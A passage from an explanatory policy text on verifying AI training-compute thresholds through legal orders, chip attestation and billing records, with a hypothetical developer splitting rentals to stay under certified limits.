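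Heim and colleagues prefer access by legal order in many cases, but this would not reveal a training run by an unknown developer, because nobody would know to ask for the data. A regulator could first be told only that some customer had passed the threshold, then seek an order for the rest.

Confidential computing could in principle disclose the least. Its hardware can also prove to an outsider which program it is running, a process called attestation:

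1. The chip calculates a short code, or fingerprint, from the software it has loaded.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key built in by the manufacturer.
3. The outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program it has already approved.

An approved program could count the operations in a training run and issue a signed statement that the total was below 10^25. The regulator would learn that one fact and nothing about the code, the data or the exact total. Lu suggests that chips could also certify where the work took place, and thinks courts would find such a scheme less burdensome because providers would not have to inspect anything.

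A certificate is only as trustworthy as the chip's maker and the approved program, and it covers only the work that program measured. Each of the five rentals by Example Labs and its affiliates could produce a truthful certificate for 2.5 × 10^25 operations, even though the rentals together exceeded 10^26.

A provider can work out from ordinary billing records how much of a customer's computing has no certificate, without seeing anything inside the customer's machines. Suppose Example Labs presented certificates for 2.6 million of the 2,879,040 accelerator-hours on its first invoice. The remaining 279,040 hours could have produced at most 2 × 10^24 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, a fifth of the EU's threshold.
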